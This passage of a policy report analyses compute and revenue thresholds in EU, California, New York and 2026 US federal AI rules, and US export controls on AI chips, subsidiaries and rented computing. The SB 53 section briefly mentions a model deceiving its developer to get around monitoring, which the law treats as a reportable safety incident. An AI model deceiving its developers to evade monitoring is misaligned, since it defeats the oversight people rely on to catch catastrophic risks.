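The revenue test works better than the cost test it replaced, because a company's revenue appears in its accounts and does not change with chip prices. The $500 million includes affiliates' revenue, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by training the model in a small subsidiary. But a well-funded start-up can train a very large model before it has much revenue. SB 53 partly addresses this by imposing some duties on any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue.

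Every such developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, with basic facts such as its intended uses, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside of a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers over the revenue limit must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their own models internally, which European rules may not cover.

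New York followed a few months later. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 used both the 10^26 test and the $100 million cost test. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, a technique the EU's rules left out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law, with the same compute and revenue figures. California's definition has no distillation clause. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The shared definitions give companies one fewer set to learn, but they still have two deadlines.

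### How many models are over the lines

Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had listed more than 30 by mid-2025. The compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions says Epoch AI's count was more than 30 in May 2026, up from about 12 a few weeks before. That jump can't have happened, because both earlier counts were already above 12. The May figure is probably too low as well, since Epoch AI had already listed more than 30 by mid-2025.

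Counts of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP depend on outside estimates, because developers seldom publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. If the compute of the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, it passed 10^27 FLOP early in 2026, a hundred times the EU threshold and ten times the American ones. The American thresholds therefore now cover models that companies sell, which they did not in 2024.

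There is no good public evidence that any developer has kept a model small to escape these rules, or that one has formally contested its status with EU regulators. Epoch AI did estimate that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, having put more of its effort into training a smaller model after the main run. But smaller models are cheaper to run, which is enough to explain that choice, and GPT-5 was almost certainly above the EU threshold anyway.

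### A taxonomy of avoidance

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) had few real cases to study, so in *Red Teaming AI Policy* they searched the AI Act for loopholes as a hacker would search software. They focused on "avoision", conduct on the border between avoidance and evasion, and included a tactic only if it was lawful, went against the Act's purpose and saved the company money. They sorted the tactics by how much of the Act a company would escape, and looked for precedents in other fields.

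| Level | Example under the AI Act | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Get outside the Act | Have a person pass on the AI's advice, so that the system seems not to act by itself | Seed companies used radiation to alter crops when the EU regulated genetic modification |
| Claim an exemption | Label commercial work as research, or release a model as "open source" with restrictive terms | Japan killed about 330 whales a year for "research" |
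| Move to a lighter category | Distil a model to below 10^25, or pick benchmarks that make it look weak | Chrysler designed a car to count as a light truck |

Nearly all of these are hypotheses. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was little documented avoidance of the Act, and most of its duties had not begun when they wrote. The precedents show that companies avoid rules when doing so is profitable, but they don't establish that avoiding the Act would be. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that making a system comply with the Act costs up to €400,000, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. The incentive to avoid the Act is therefore probably stronger for small companies than for the handful that train the largest models. However, systemic-risk duties cost more than €400,000, so the estimates may understate what a large developer could save.

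The Commission's guidelines, published weeks after the paper, addressed some of the tactics. A licence no longer counts as open source if it bans commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences have done. A company also cannot claim the open-source exemption for a model offered only on its own ad-supported website. The guidelines do less about weak benchmarks. A developer above 10^25 FLOP has to prove that its model is unremarkable, and the Commission can weigh the training compute against favourable test results, but a developer below the threshold doesn't have to disclose its scores. The guidelines themselves create a loophole for distillation, because they don't count the teacher model's training compute toward the student's total.

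Yew and colleagues also suggested that a company could train a model across many scattered devices and then plausibly claim not to know its total compute. The guidelines weaken that excuse because they call for an estimate before training starts and allow it to be off by up to 30%.

### The federal framework of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which used no compute threshold. According to Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right*, it told the National Security Agency and three other bodies to build classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agency would set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Mondaq explains that developers of such models were to volunteer access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, and Lawfare reports that its critics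 had worried about compulsory licensing. The signed order said that nothing in it authorised such licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the department let them return on 1 July. Foreigners can use any model on public sale, so restricting a model's export can in effect stop its release at home as well. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reports that only a small set of American companies got it at first. In July CNBC reported that officials were choosing who received new models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (reprinted in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*,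 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

Conner calls the result de facto licensing, and the events of June support him. A developer that has seen a competitor's product withdrawn will not treat the 30-day review as optional. The order's disclaimer still matters because a company could refuse review without breaking the order, but the government might then act against it under other laws.

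The administration has not published the framework that the order required. The Center for American Progress quotes a description of the models it covers as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This is almost the EU's wording, but the EU also gives developers a number they can check in advance, a procedure for disputing the result and a right to reasons. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain the text of the American framework. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

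The president and leading AI companies added a third layer on 29 September by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments apply to companies by name, so there is no threshold to stay under, but they do not cover developers that have not signed.

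### What discretion costs

The government pulled two models off the market ten days after signing an order, and put them back 19 days later. The Commission spent at least nine months considering whether to change one number. Speed matters when a new model can find security holes faster than companies can fix them. A classified capability test can also catch a model that has dangerous skills but took little compute to train, which counting FLOP can miss. Developers cannot aim just below a score they do not know. The letter that stopped Nvidia's H20 sales had the same advantage.

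But the federal framework gives up the advance notice that a compute threshold provides. A developer finds out whether the review applies only after it has finished the model and spent the money, and it may not learn why. Paul Weiss expects that the government may never publish the benchmarks, because they are classified. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Tax courts also apply a broad standard with hindsight, but later taxpayers can learn from their published reasons, whereas other developers learn from a secret decision about one model only that the government can act.

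Discretion can also favour companies that officials already know. Kristian Stout's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, published by the International Center for Law & Economics, praised the order's focus on security but warned that it could become a gatekeeping system that protects incumbents. OpenAI's quick promise to take part, which Lawfare describes, is consistent with that worry, though OpenAI had little to gain from refusing. Because the review is voluntary, it cannot reach a developer that does not want to cooperate, and the government must fall back on export controls.

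PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry had begun to miss the Biden administration's approach. Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required reports but gave officials no power to stop a release.

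## Subsidiaries and rented computing, 2023 to November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can try to buy them through a subsidiary abroad, in Malaysia for example, or rent time on chips that a data centre there owns. BIS began requiring a licence for the subsidiary's purchases in 2023, and for large-scale rentals only in November 2026. Between those dates, it made the 2023 rule hard to interpret.

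### A licence that follows the owner

The first chip rule mostly controlled destinations. A seller needed a licence to ship an H100 to Shanghai, but not to a Shanghai company's office in Kuala Lumpur. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a test based on who owns the buyer. From 17 November 2023, a seller needed a licence to send a controlled chip anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, had its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Putting a Singapore holding company between the buyer and a Chinese parent did not remove the requirement.

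This test covers the buyer but not the buyer's customers. A Malaysian data-centre company with Malaysian owners could import H100s without a licence and rent them to a laboratory in Beijing. The law firm Wiley explains why in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, and it repeated this in 2014. The chip stays where it is while the customer sends instructions and gets results back, so the conclusion was reasonable when few companies rented supercomputers.

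The Commerce Department first tried to find out who was renting. In January 2024 it proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify foreign customers' identities, roughly as banks do, and report any who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have gathered information but not stopped anyone from renting, and it would not have covered a Malaysian company that owned its own chips. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a consultancy's December memorandum, suggested that the department might update the proposal by the end of the year. The Biden administration left office without completing the rule.

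The Trump administration's first step came in May 2025, when BIS warned foreign companies against training models for Chinese customers if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS said it might put companies that did so on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American products. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, this could happen "even where no export violation occurs". The warning gave data centres with ordinary commercial customers in China little reason to change anything.

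On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled products over the internet. The bill still had to pass the Senate, where two Republicans and two Democrats backed a matching bill, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. By then, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* had called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import chips.

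### How a patch unsettled an older rule

While Congress debated renting, exporters were no longer sure about subsidiaries. The trouble came from where BIS had put the requirement.

1. Until January 2025 the licence for subsidiaries was in section 744.23 of the export regulations. It covered the strictest class of chips, which the regulations mark ".a", and the weaker chips in the notice tier, marked ".b".
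2. The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence for ".a" chips made a separate requirement for Chinese subsidiaries redundant, so BIS moved the ".a" part to section 742.6, where it became part of the worldwide requirement.
3. After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, an exporter who checked section 744.23 no longer found the ".a" chips there. The text that did cover them belonged to a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce.

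On paper, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary still clearly needed a licence for a weak data-centre chip, but it was uncertain whether it needed one for an H200. The American check-the-box rule, which introduced a new way of classifying companies, had a similar side effect because it changed the tax on interest payments.

BIS could have ended the doubt by repealing the Diffusion Rule and moving the older requirement back. It sent a replacement to the White House office that reviews regulations on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Two months later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the May 2025 press release was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted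 to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) inferred that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. If so, companies that relied on the press release to ship chips to Poland might have been breaking a rule the government had told them to ignore.

On 31 May 2026, BIS addressed subsidiaries in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), saying that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for ".a" chips. BIS argued that the promise of May 2025 covered only the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, and this one was older. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) described the guidance as closing "an ambiguity created by the AI Diffusion Rule rollback". On 17 June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance covered servers containing the chips as well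 as the chips themselves.

BIS's position is that there never was a gap. Its argument is convincing on intent, since nothing suggests that officials meant to let Chinese subsidiaries buy H200s freely. But exporters have to follow the text, and for a year the text supported both readings. BIS also told data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using, storing or servicing their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice". Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) takes this to include data centres that may have received chips without the required licence. American export law normally forbids people to use or service a product they know was exported illegally. BIS would probably not have needed to offer this reprieve if every exporter had understood the rule from the start.

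No good public count exists of the chips that subsidiaries bought in those twelve months, and the available figures cover a wider range of deals. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the data-centre company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so that much power would run about 1.2 million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips, which use more power each. But chips that physically reached China were mostly smuggled, so this estimate is of little use for measuring purchases by subsidiaries or computing rented abroad.

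### Companies that belong to listed companies

The Entity List also had an ownership gap. BIS names companies on it one at a time, and a listed company's subsidiary could usually keep buying American products unless BIS had named it too. An interim final rule of 30 September 2025, known as the Affiliates Rule, automatically extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly (BIS, 2025). The rule also counts stakes held by unlisted companies that are restricted because of their owners.

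If one listed company owns 30% of a data centre and another owns 20%, their stakes add up to 50%, so the data centre faces the same restrictions as its owners. If a listed company owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, then A is restricted because of its owner and B is restricted because of A, even though the listed company's indirect share of B is only 25%. An exporter therefore has to trace every layer of a customer's ownership, sometimes through countries with no public company register. A single stake of 49% would not trigger the rule.

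The Affiliates Rule differs from the ultimate-parent test, which applies to AI chips and depends on where a company has its headquarters. The rule applies to all the products that American export law restricts for listed companies, which can be from any country.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the truce between the two governments. On 9 November China announced that it would suspend its own restrictions on certain American companies for another two months, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms*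 (2026) ties to the latest round of trade talks. BIS has changed its policy but not the rule's wording, so the rule's amendments to five parts of the regulations are due to take effect again when the suspension ends, unless the two governments move the date again.

In the meantime BIS is naming companies individually again. On 23 November 2026 it added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List with immediate effect, according to the Japanese news report *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Three of the seven have "Megaspeed" in their names. If one of those three owned the others, the suspended rule would have covered all three as soon as BIS listed the owner.

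### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its 132-page rule on rented computing on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. In an unusual press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The officials who answer exporters' questions will therefore be interpreting a rule that BIS did not write.

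BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The rule restricts sending the chips and does not declare that renting them out is an export. Significant means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP, the combined TPP of the chips involved. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS expects sellers to investigate who owns and controls their customers. BIS will consider applications case by case.

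The position of a Chinese company that wanted Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia has changed as follows:

| Period | Its Malaysian subsidiary buys the chips | It rents them from a Malaysian-owned data centre |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to November 2023 | No licence | No licence |
| November 2023 to May 2025 | Licence | No licence |
| May 2025 to May 2026 | Licence, as BIS later confirmed | No licence |
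| June to mid-November 2026 | Licence | No licence |
| From 19 November 2026 | Licence | Licence if the centre gives such companies more than 12 million TPP |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a later change of use also needs a licence, even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original sale. Otherwise, a data centre could import its chips first and sign Chinese customers later. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement. American export rules normally ignore foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but BIS removed that allowance here.

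The provision on later changes is probably the legally weakest. When a Malaysian company signs a new customer in Beijing, its chips stay in the same racks, and BIS had said for 17 years that selling computing power was not an export. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about data centres that already had such customers "significant but contestable". The Remote Access Security Act would have strengthened BIS's position, because Congress would have granted the power explicitly. The rule also appears to leave out chips that stay in the United States, since they are never exported. A Chinese company could still rent those chips, and the unfinished proposal on identifying cloud customers was meant for the American providers that rent them out.

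Other provisions have different causes. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies run on AI chips to choose which products or posts to show people, because BIS does not see them as the same threat. This resembles the 2023 exemption for gaming chips, but it depends on what the customer does with the chip rather than how the manufacturer sells it. The same servers can switch from ranking advertisements to training a language model within a day, so an operator has to know its customers' work quite well.

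To curb evasion, sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. So an American cloud company can stock its data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but a Malaysian competitor cannot, even if all its customers are Malaysian. Both need a licence if they supply Chinese companies above the limit. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in American export controls.

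The rule also repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, 18 months after BIS said it would. It keeps the licence exception for companies that manufacture with advanced chips, and the worldwide reach of the control on chips made abroad with American technology. It tightens the presumption that foundries must rebut. Although the new rule is long, it simplifies matters for exporters, who no longer have to work out which parts of an unenforced rule still bind them.

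### Counting to 12 million

An H200 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit equals about 758 H200s. The Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer in the middle group of countries import more than twice that many each year without a licence, though the new limit applies to continuing access and not to a year's purchases.

Running at full speed, 758 H200s would need about five months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and 42 years to perform 10^27, roughly the size of the largest training runs in 2026. The limit therefore rules out the largest runs by a wide margin but still allows substantial ones. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of 32.4 million. On a cluster just under the limit, the same run would have taken a little over five months.

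The limit also allows a customer to rent fewer chips as chips improve. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of roughly 40,000, so a data centre reaches 12 million with about 300 of them. The limit on computing power stays the same while the largest training runs keep growing. BIS built no adjustment for either trend into the 12 million figure, or at least none that the lawyers commenting on the rule have pointed out.

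The hardest part is deciding what to add together. The rule counts "linked data centers" as one. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities connected by a network so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a company rents 300 H200s to Chinese customers at each of three sites. Each site provides 4.7 million TPP, well below the limit, but together they provide 14.2 million. The company needs a licence if the sites are linked, but not if they run separately.

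The purpose is to stop an operator from dividing one large data centre into several small ones on paper. But cloud companies routinely copy customers' data between sites and move work to wherever there is spare capacity, mostly for reliability. Those connections do not necessarily make three sites useful as one training cluster, since training requires much faster links than copying files does. A test based on connection speed, like the one BIS floated for chips in 2023, would have tracked that difference better but been harder to check from outside.

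It is also unclear whose use counts. BIS's explanation refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Suppose ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H200s from the same data centre. The centre needs a licence if their use is added together, at 15.8 million TPP, but not if each firm's 1.6 million is counted separately. Adding them up would burden a cloud company with many small customers, although none of those customers could train a large model. Counting them separately would require the operator to know which customers belong to the same group, and BIS already expects the operator to investigate ownership.

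The recommender exemption also complicates the total. A Chinese online shop might rent 1,000 H200s and use 600 to recommend products and 400 to run a chatbot. If the exempt chips count towards the total, the shop is over the limit. If they don't, it uses only 6.3 million TPP. The shop might also change the split every hour. TPP measures what chips can do, not how long they are used, so renting 1,000 chips for one afternoon could in principle count the same as renting them for a year. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how TPP is added up to be among the main subjects of public comment.

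### Deadlines, costs and reactions

Data centres that already had Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which could stop them from buying more chips. This is milder than a penalty for breaking the law, but still serious, because a data centre that cannot buy new chips will fall behind its competitors within a few years. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can be completed by 21 December.

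AIAIAI.FYI reported on 5 December that SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. The report came only 16 days after the rule took effect, so the figure mostly reflects uncertainty. Some of the delayed deals may go ahead once BIS has decided on licences, and others may move to operators or countries where no licence is needed. The cost to American companies would be less than $12.58 billion, since much of this revenue belongs to foreign data centres.

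SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train their models at home and answer users' questions from data centres abroad. The design of the limit makes that plausible. An eight-chip server can answer many people's questions on its own, so a company can spread that work over many modest sites, which it cannot do with a large training run. The rule would then slow training, which is what BIS says it wants, much more than it slows the use of finished models, though the distinction between training and use matters less for reasoning models.

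Opinions differ on whether the old route was a failure. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, discusses a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on the AI industry, argues that most of what the Journal described was "a system the US government chose", and for good reasons. He has a point, because officials had confirmed twice that renting was outside the rules, and a government that wanted the world to build on American chips could count rented ones as a success. But the 2023 rule was plainly meant to keep advanced computing power away from Chinese companies wherever they were, and renting defeated that aim without anyone breaking a rule.

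BIS again skipped public comment before putting the rule into force, citing its powers under the 2018 export control law. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve such interim final rules for emergencies. Speed was easier to justify in 2022, when there was a risk of stockpiling. This time the route had been open and publicly known for three years, and BIS still gave existing data centres another three months. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. The Affiliates Rule comes back into force nine days before that, unless the two governments extend its suspension again. After comments close, BIS will have 29 days to answer the questions about counting before data centres have to hold a licence or cut off their customers.

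## How much the chip rules grew

Between October 2022 and November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published roughly 300 pages of rules on AI chips in the Federal Register. The first rule was about 30 pages long, the same length as the first Basel accord on bank capital.

### The count

The table counts limits and licence exceptions as well as pages, because page counts measure how much BIS wrote rather than how much a seller has to check. A limit is a number used to determine whether a seller needs a licence or how BIS will treat an application. A licence exception lets a seller ship without a licence if it meets set conditions.

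The 2022 rule had seven limits: the processing and interconnect limits for the main tier, two more for the lower tier, and three in the definition of a supercomputer. The count excludes chipmaking equipment, deadlines, reporting triggers and warnings, and a limit that rises on a published schedule counts as one. Figures in brackets are running totals. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) gives the page range of the last rule. The other page counts follow the Register's own numbering, and some are rounded.

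| Rule | Pages | Limits | New licence exceptions | Later fixes | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, first rule | About 30 | +7 (7) | 0 | October 2023 | New policy |
| October 2023, chips and equipment | About 60, plus 32 | +5, −1 (11) | +1 (1) | April 2024 | Avoidance, evasion, edge cases, technical change |
| April 2024, corrections | About 30 | 0 (11) | +1 (2) | | Edge cases, drafting errors |
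| December 2024, memory and equipment | 41 | +2 (13) | +1 (3) | January 2025 | Avoidance, evasion, technical change |
| 15 January 2025, AI Diffusion Rule | About 40 | +9 (22) | +3 (6) | Amended a day later, dropped in May 2025 | Mostly policy |
| 16 January 2025, foundries | 24 | +3 (25) | 0 (6) | February 2025, April 2026, November 2026 | Evasion |
| February 2025, correction | 4 | 0 (25) | 0 (6) | | Drafting error |
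| January 2026, H200 sales | At least 4 | +3 (28) | 0 (6) | | Policy |
| April 2026, new deadline | About 2 | 0 (28) | 0 (6) | | More time for applicants and BIS |
| November 2026, rented computing | 30 | +1, −9 (20) | −2 (4) | Comments open until January 2027 | Avoidance, evasion, policy |

The table understates the December 2024 rule, which dealt largely with the machines that make chips. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new and eight revised entries on the control list.

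BIS published about 105 pages of chip rules in the six weeks to 16 January 2025, just before President Biden left office, and only about 40 in the 22 months that followed. The number of limits peaked at 28 in January 2026 and then fell to 20.

The peak is misleading because nine of those limits belonged to the Diffusion Rule and companies never had to obey them. Four capped the computing power that buyers, countries or approved companies could receive, two restricted where American cloud companies could put their chips, and three concerned model weights. Gayed's list of what BIS repealed in November 2026 covers all nine. Without them the total runs 7, 11, 13, 16, 19, 20, or about three new limits a year. The limits that sellers faced therefore grew fairly steadily, and BIS reversed almost none of that growth. Morrison Foerster describes a clear long-term expansion that has come "in fits and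 starts", which fits both series.

A particular seller has to check far fewer than 20 numbers. A company that wants to ship an H200 to Shanghai can skip the density tests, because the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is already over the main limit of 4,800. It then has to check the two performance limits for case-by-case review and the cap on volume. A company designing a new data-centre chip for China has to consider all six limits in the 2023 tiers, and possibly the memory limit. The burden is heaviest for products near a limit, which are also the most likely to be designed around it.

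### What page counts miss

Much of a rule's length is explanation. In the October 2023 chip rule, BIS answered comments on many topics before it reached the amendments. The February 2025 correction changed one row of a licensing table but took up four pages, because BIS reprinted the whole entry for AI chips and added the usual legal statements. Page counts also depend on format. The November 2026 rule was 132 typescript pages when BIS released it and 30 pages in the Federal Register.

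The January 2026 rule begins halfway down a page of the Federal Register (2026), below the end of a notice in which the Commerce Department deleted parts of an old regulation on using official mail to help find missing children. One of the deleted sections required a report by June 1987, and another named a contact person who had since died. Rules can easily stay in force for decades after they stop being useful if nobody has a reason to remove them.

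A repeal adds pages to the Federal Register even though it shortens the regulations. The Diffusion Rule took up about 40 pages, and the November 2026 rule used some of its 30 pages to remove it. Both rules amended ten parts of the export regulations. A page total counts the Diffusion Rule and its removal as growth, although most of the rule is gone.

Page counts also miss rules that never appear in the Register. The letter that stopped Nvidia's H20 sales in April 2025 added no pages, nor did the May 2025 announcement that BIS would not enforce the Diffusion Rule or the May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries. Each time, a company that read only the published regulations would have misjudged what it could sell.

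Cross-references are a better guide to what Ruhl and Salzman call system burden. By February 2025, a chip's status under the main AI chip entry helped determine how ten other entries treated products containing it. A mistake about one chip's status could therefore lead to mistakes about servers, encryption products and software.

### Corrections that needed correcting

The foundry rule shows how easily errors enter rules like these. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a licensing table that applied the main requirement to the whole chip entry "except" the strictest class, the chips the rule was about. This contradicted another section of the regulations, which already required a worldwide licence for that class. The bureau corrected the table 29 days later.

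The corrected entry still had problems. BIS had raised the transistor limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory to 35 billion for exports completed "in 2027" and to 40 billion for those completed "in 2029 or thereafter". Read literally, the limit drops back to 30 billion in 2028. Another paragraph requires foundries to presume that certain chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors belong in the strictest class, although the paragraphs before it use the same figure to show that a chip does not belong there. Foundries could probably work out what BIS meant, but they would have needed legal advice to be sure.

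Nearly every major rule in the table needed a fix within about a year. BIS used the January 2025 foundry rule to amend and clarify the December 2024 rule, issued six weeks earlier. This is partly because BIS issued these rules quickly, without taking comments first. Under the 2018 export control law, rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely", and BIS has mostly given priority to timeliness.

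### What companies told the government

The commenter who thought only a few experts could understand the October 2022 rule was not the only one to object to its complexity. Another told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the complexity would lead to misunderstandings and violations, so simpler controls would serve the agency's aims better. A third said that BIS itself had not seemed ready to advise the public shortly after the rule was published. BIS replied that it had trained its staff, held an hour-long public briefing on the day of publication and posted answers to common questions.

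BIS also said it was simplifying the chip calculation, which was partly true. It replaced four sub-paragraphs with a clearer formula and dropped the interconnect limit, which made each calculation easier. But the number of limits in the main chip entry rose from two to six, so sellers had more results to compare. The same rule also added a temporary licence, a licence exception and five warning signs for exporters to watch for.

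The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the complaints in its December 2024 report, *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. Its staff analysed BIS's summaries of 145 public comments on the 2022 and 2023 rules, and interviewed four chip companies, a lawyer hired by companies and two industry associations. They sorted the problems into ten categories, including the rules' clarity, complexity and breadth, the cost of compliance and the lack of time to prepare.

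GAO heard that two engineers could interpret the same part of a rule in completely different ways. Companies had hired staff and outside lawyers to deal with the rules. One company with a factory in China struggled to get its suppliers to understand what they could still ship, which disrupted its supply chain. Some companies stopped exporting until they understood the rules, and some dropped customers they thought might worry BIS. Commenters had predicted this over-compliance in 2022.

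The interviewees did not agree on which problem was worst, and several said the problems were connected. Some also told GAO that BIS had become better at dealing with them. GAO pooled comments on the earlier and later rules, so its figures cannot show whether the 2023 rewrite reduced confusion. The sample was also small, with seven interviews, all with companies or their representatives. GAO did not assess whether the rules worked, so its report covers the burdens of complexity but not the rules' benefits to the country.

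BIS wrote an elaborate notice procedure for chips just below the strictest class, but companies largely avoided that category. BIS had expected about 3,000 notices a year under the exception for these chips. GAO reported that BIS had received 66 since the exception began in October 2023. Sellers may have given up on those products, but Nvidia had also redesigned its fastest gaming card to avoid the notice, and its H20 was below the notice tier from the start.

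BIS's paperwork estimates are not much better as a measure of burden. BIS estimated that a standard licence application took 29.4 minutes in February 2025 and 29.7 minutes in January 2026, when it also began asking H200 sellers for much more evidence. It estimated that the foundry rule would add 385 hours for 1,704 submissions, and that the 2026 extension would also add 385 hours, for 20 more approved designers. BIS may simply have carried the number over.

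### Can BIS keep up?

BIS had roughly 600 staff in 2024 to handle all the products under its export controls, from machine tools to chips. In the 2023 fiscal year it processed about 38,000 licence applications, taking 38 days on average. Reuters reported in August 2025 that turmoil at the agency had left thousands of applications waiting, and quoted an official who called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. AI chips were only part of that backlog, and Reuters blamed management more than the length of the rules.

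The evidence from the chip rules is thinner but supports the same conclusion. In October 2024 BIS was still reviewing comments on its October 2023 rules, although the deadline for the first round had passed ten months earlier. In April 2026, six days before the deadline for chip designers in allied countries to apply for approval, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that deadline to 31 December 2026, partly to give the agency more time to process the applications.

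Recent rules rely more on officials' judgement. A presumption of denial needs little staff time, because most companies don't apply. Case-by-case review of H200 sales, approved lists of designers and licences for data centres require officials to read evidence. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 2026 to obtain a licence. Under a presidential order from 1995, BIS has up to 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president. BIS could therefore take the whole period to answer a data centre that applied on the first day and still meet its deadline.

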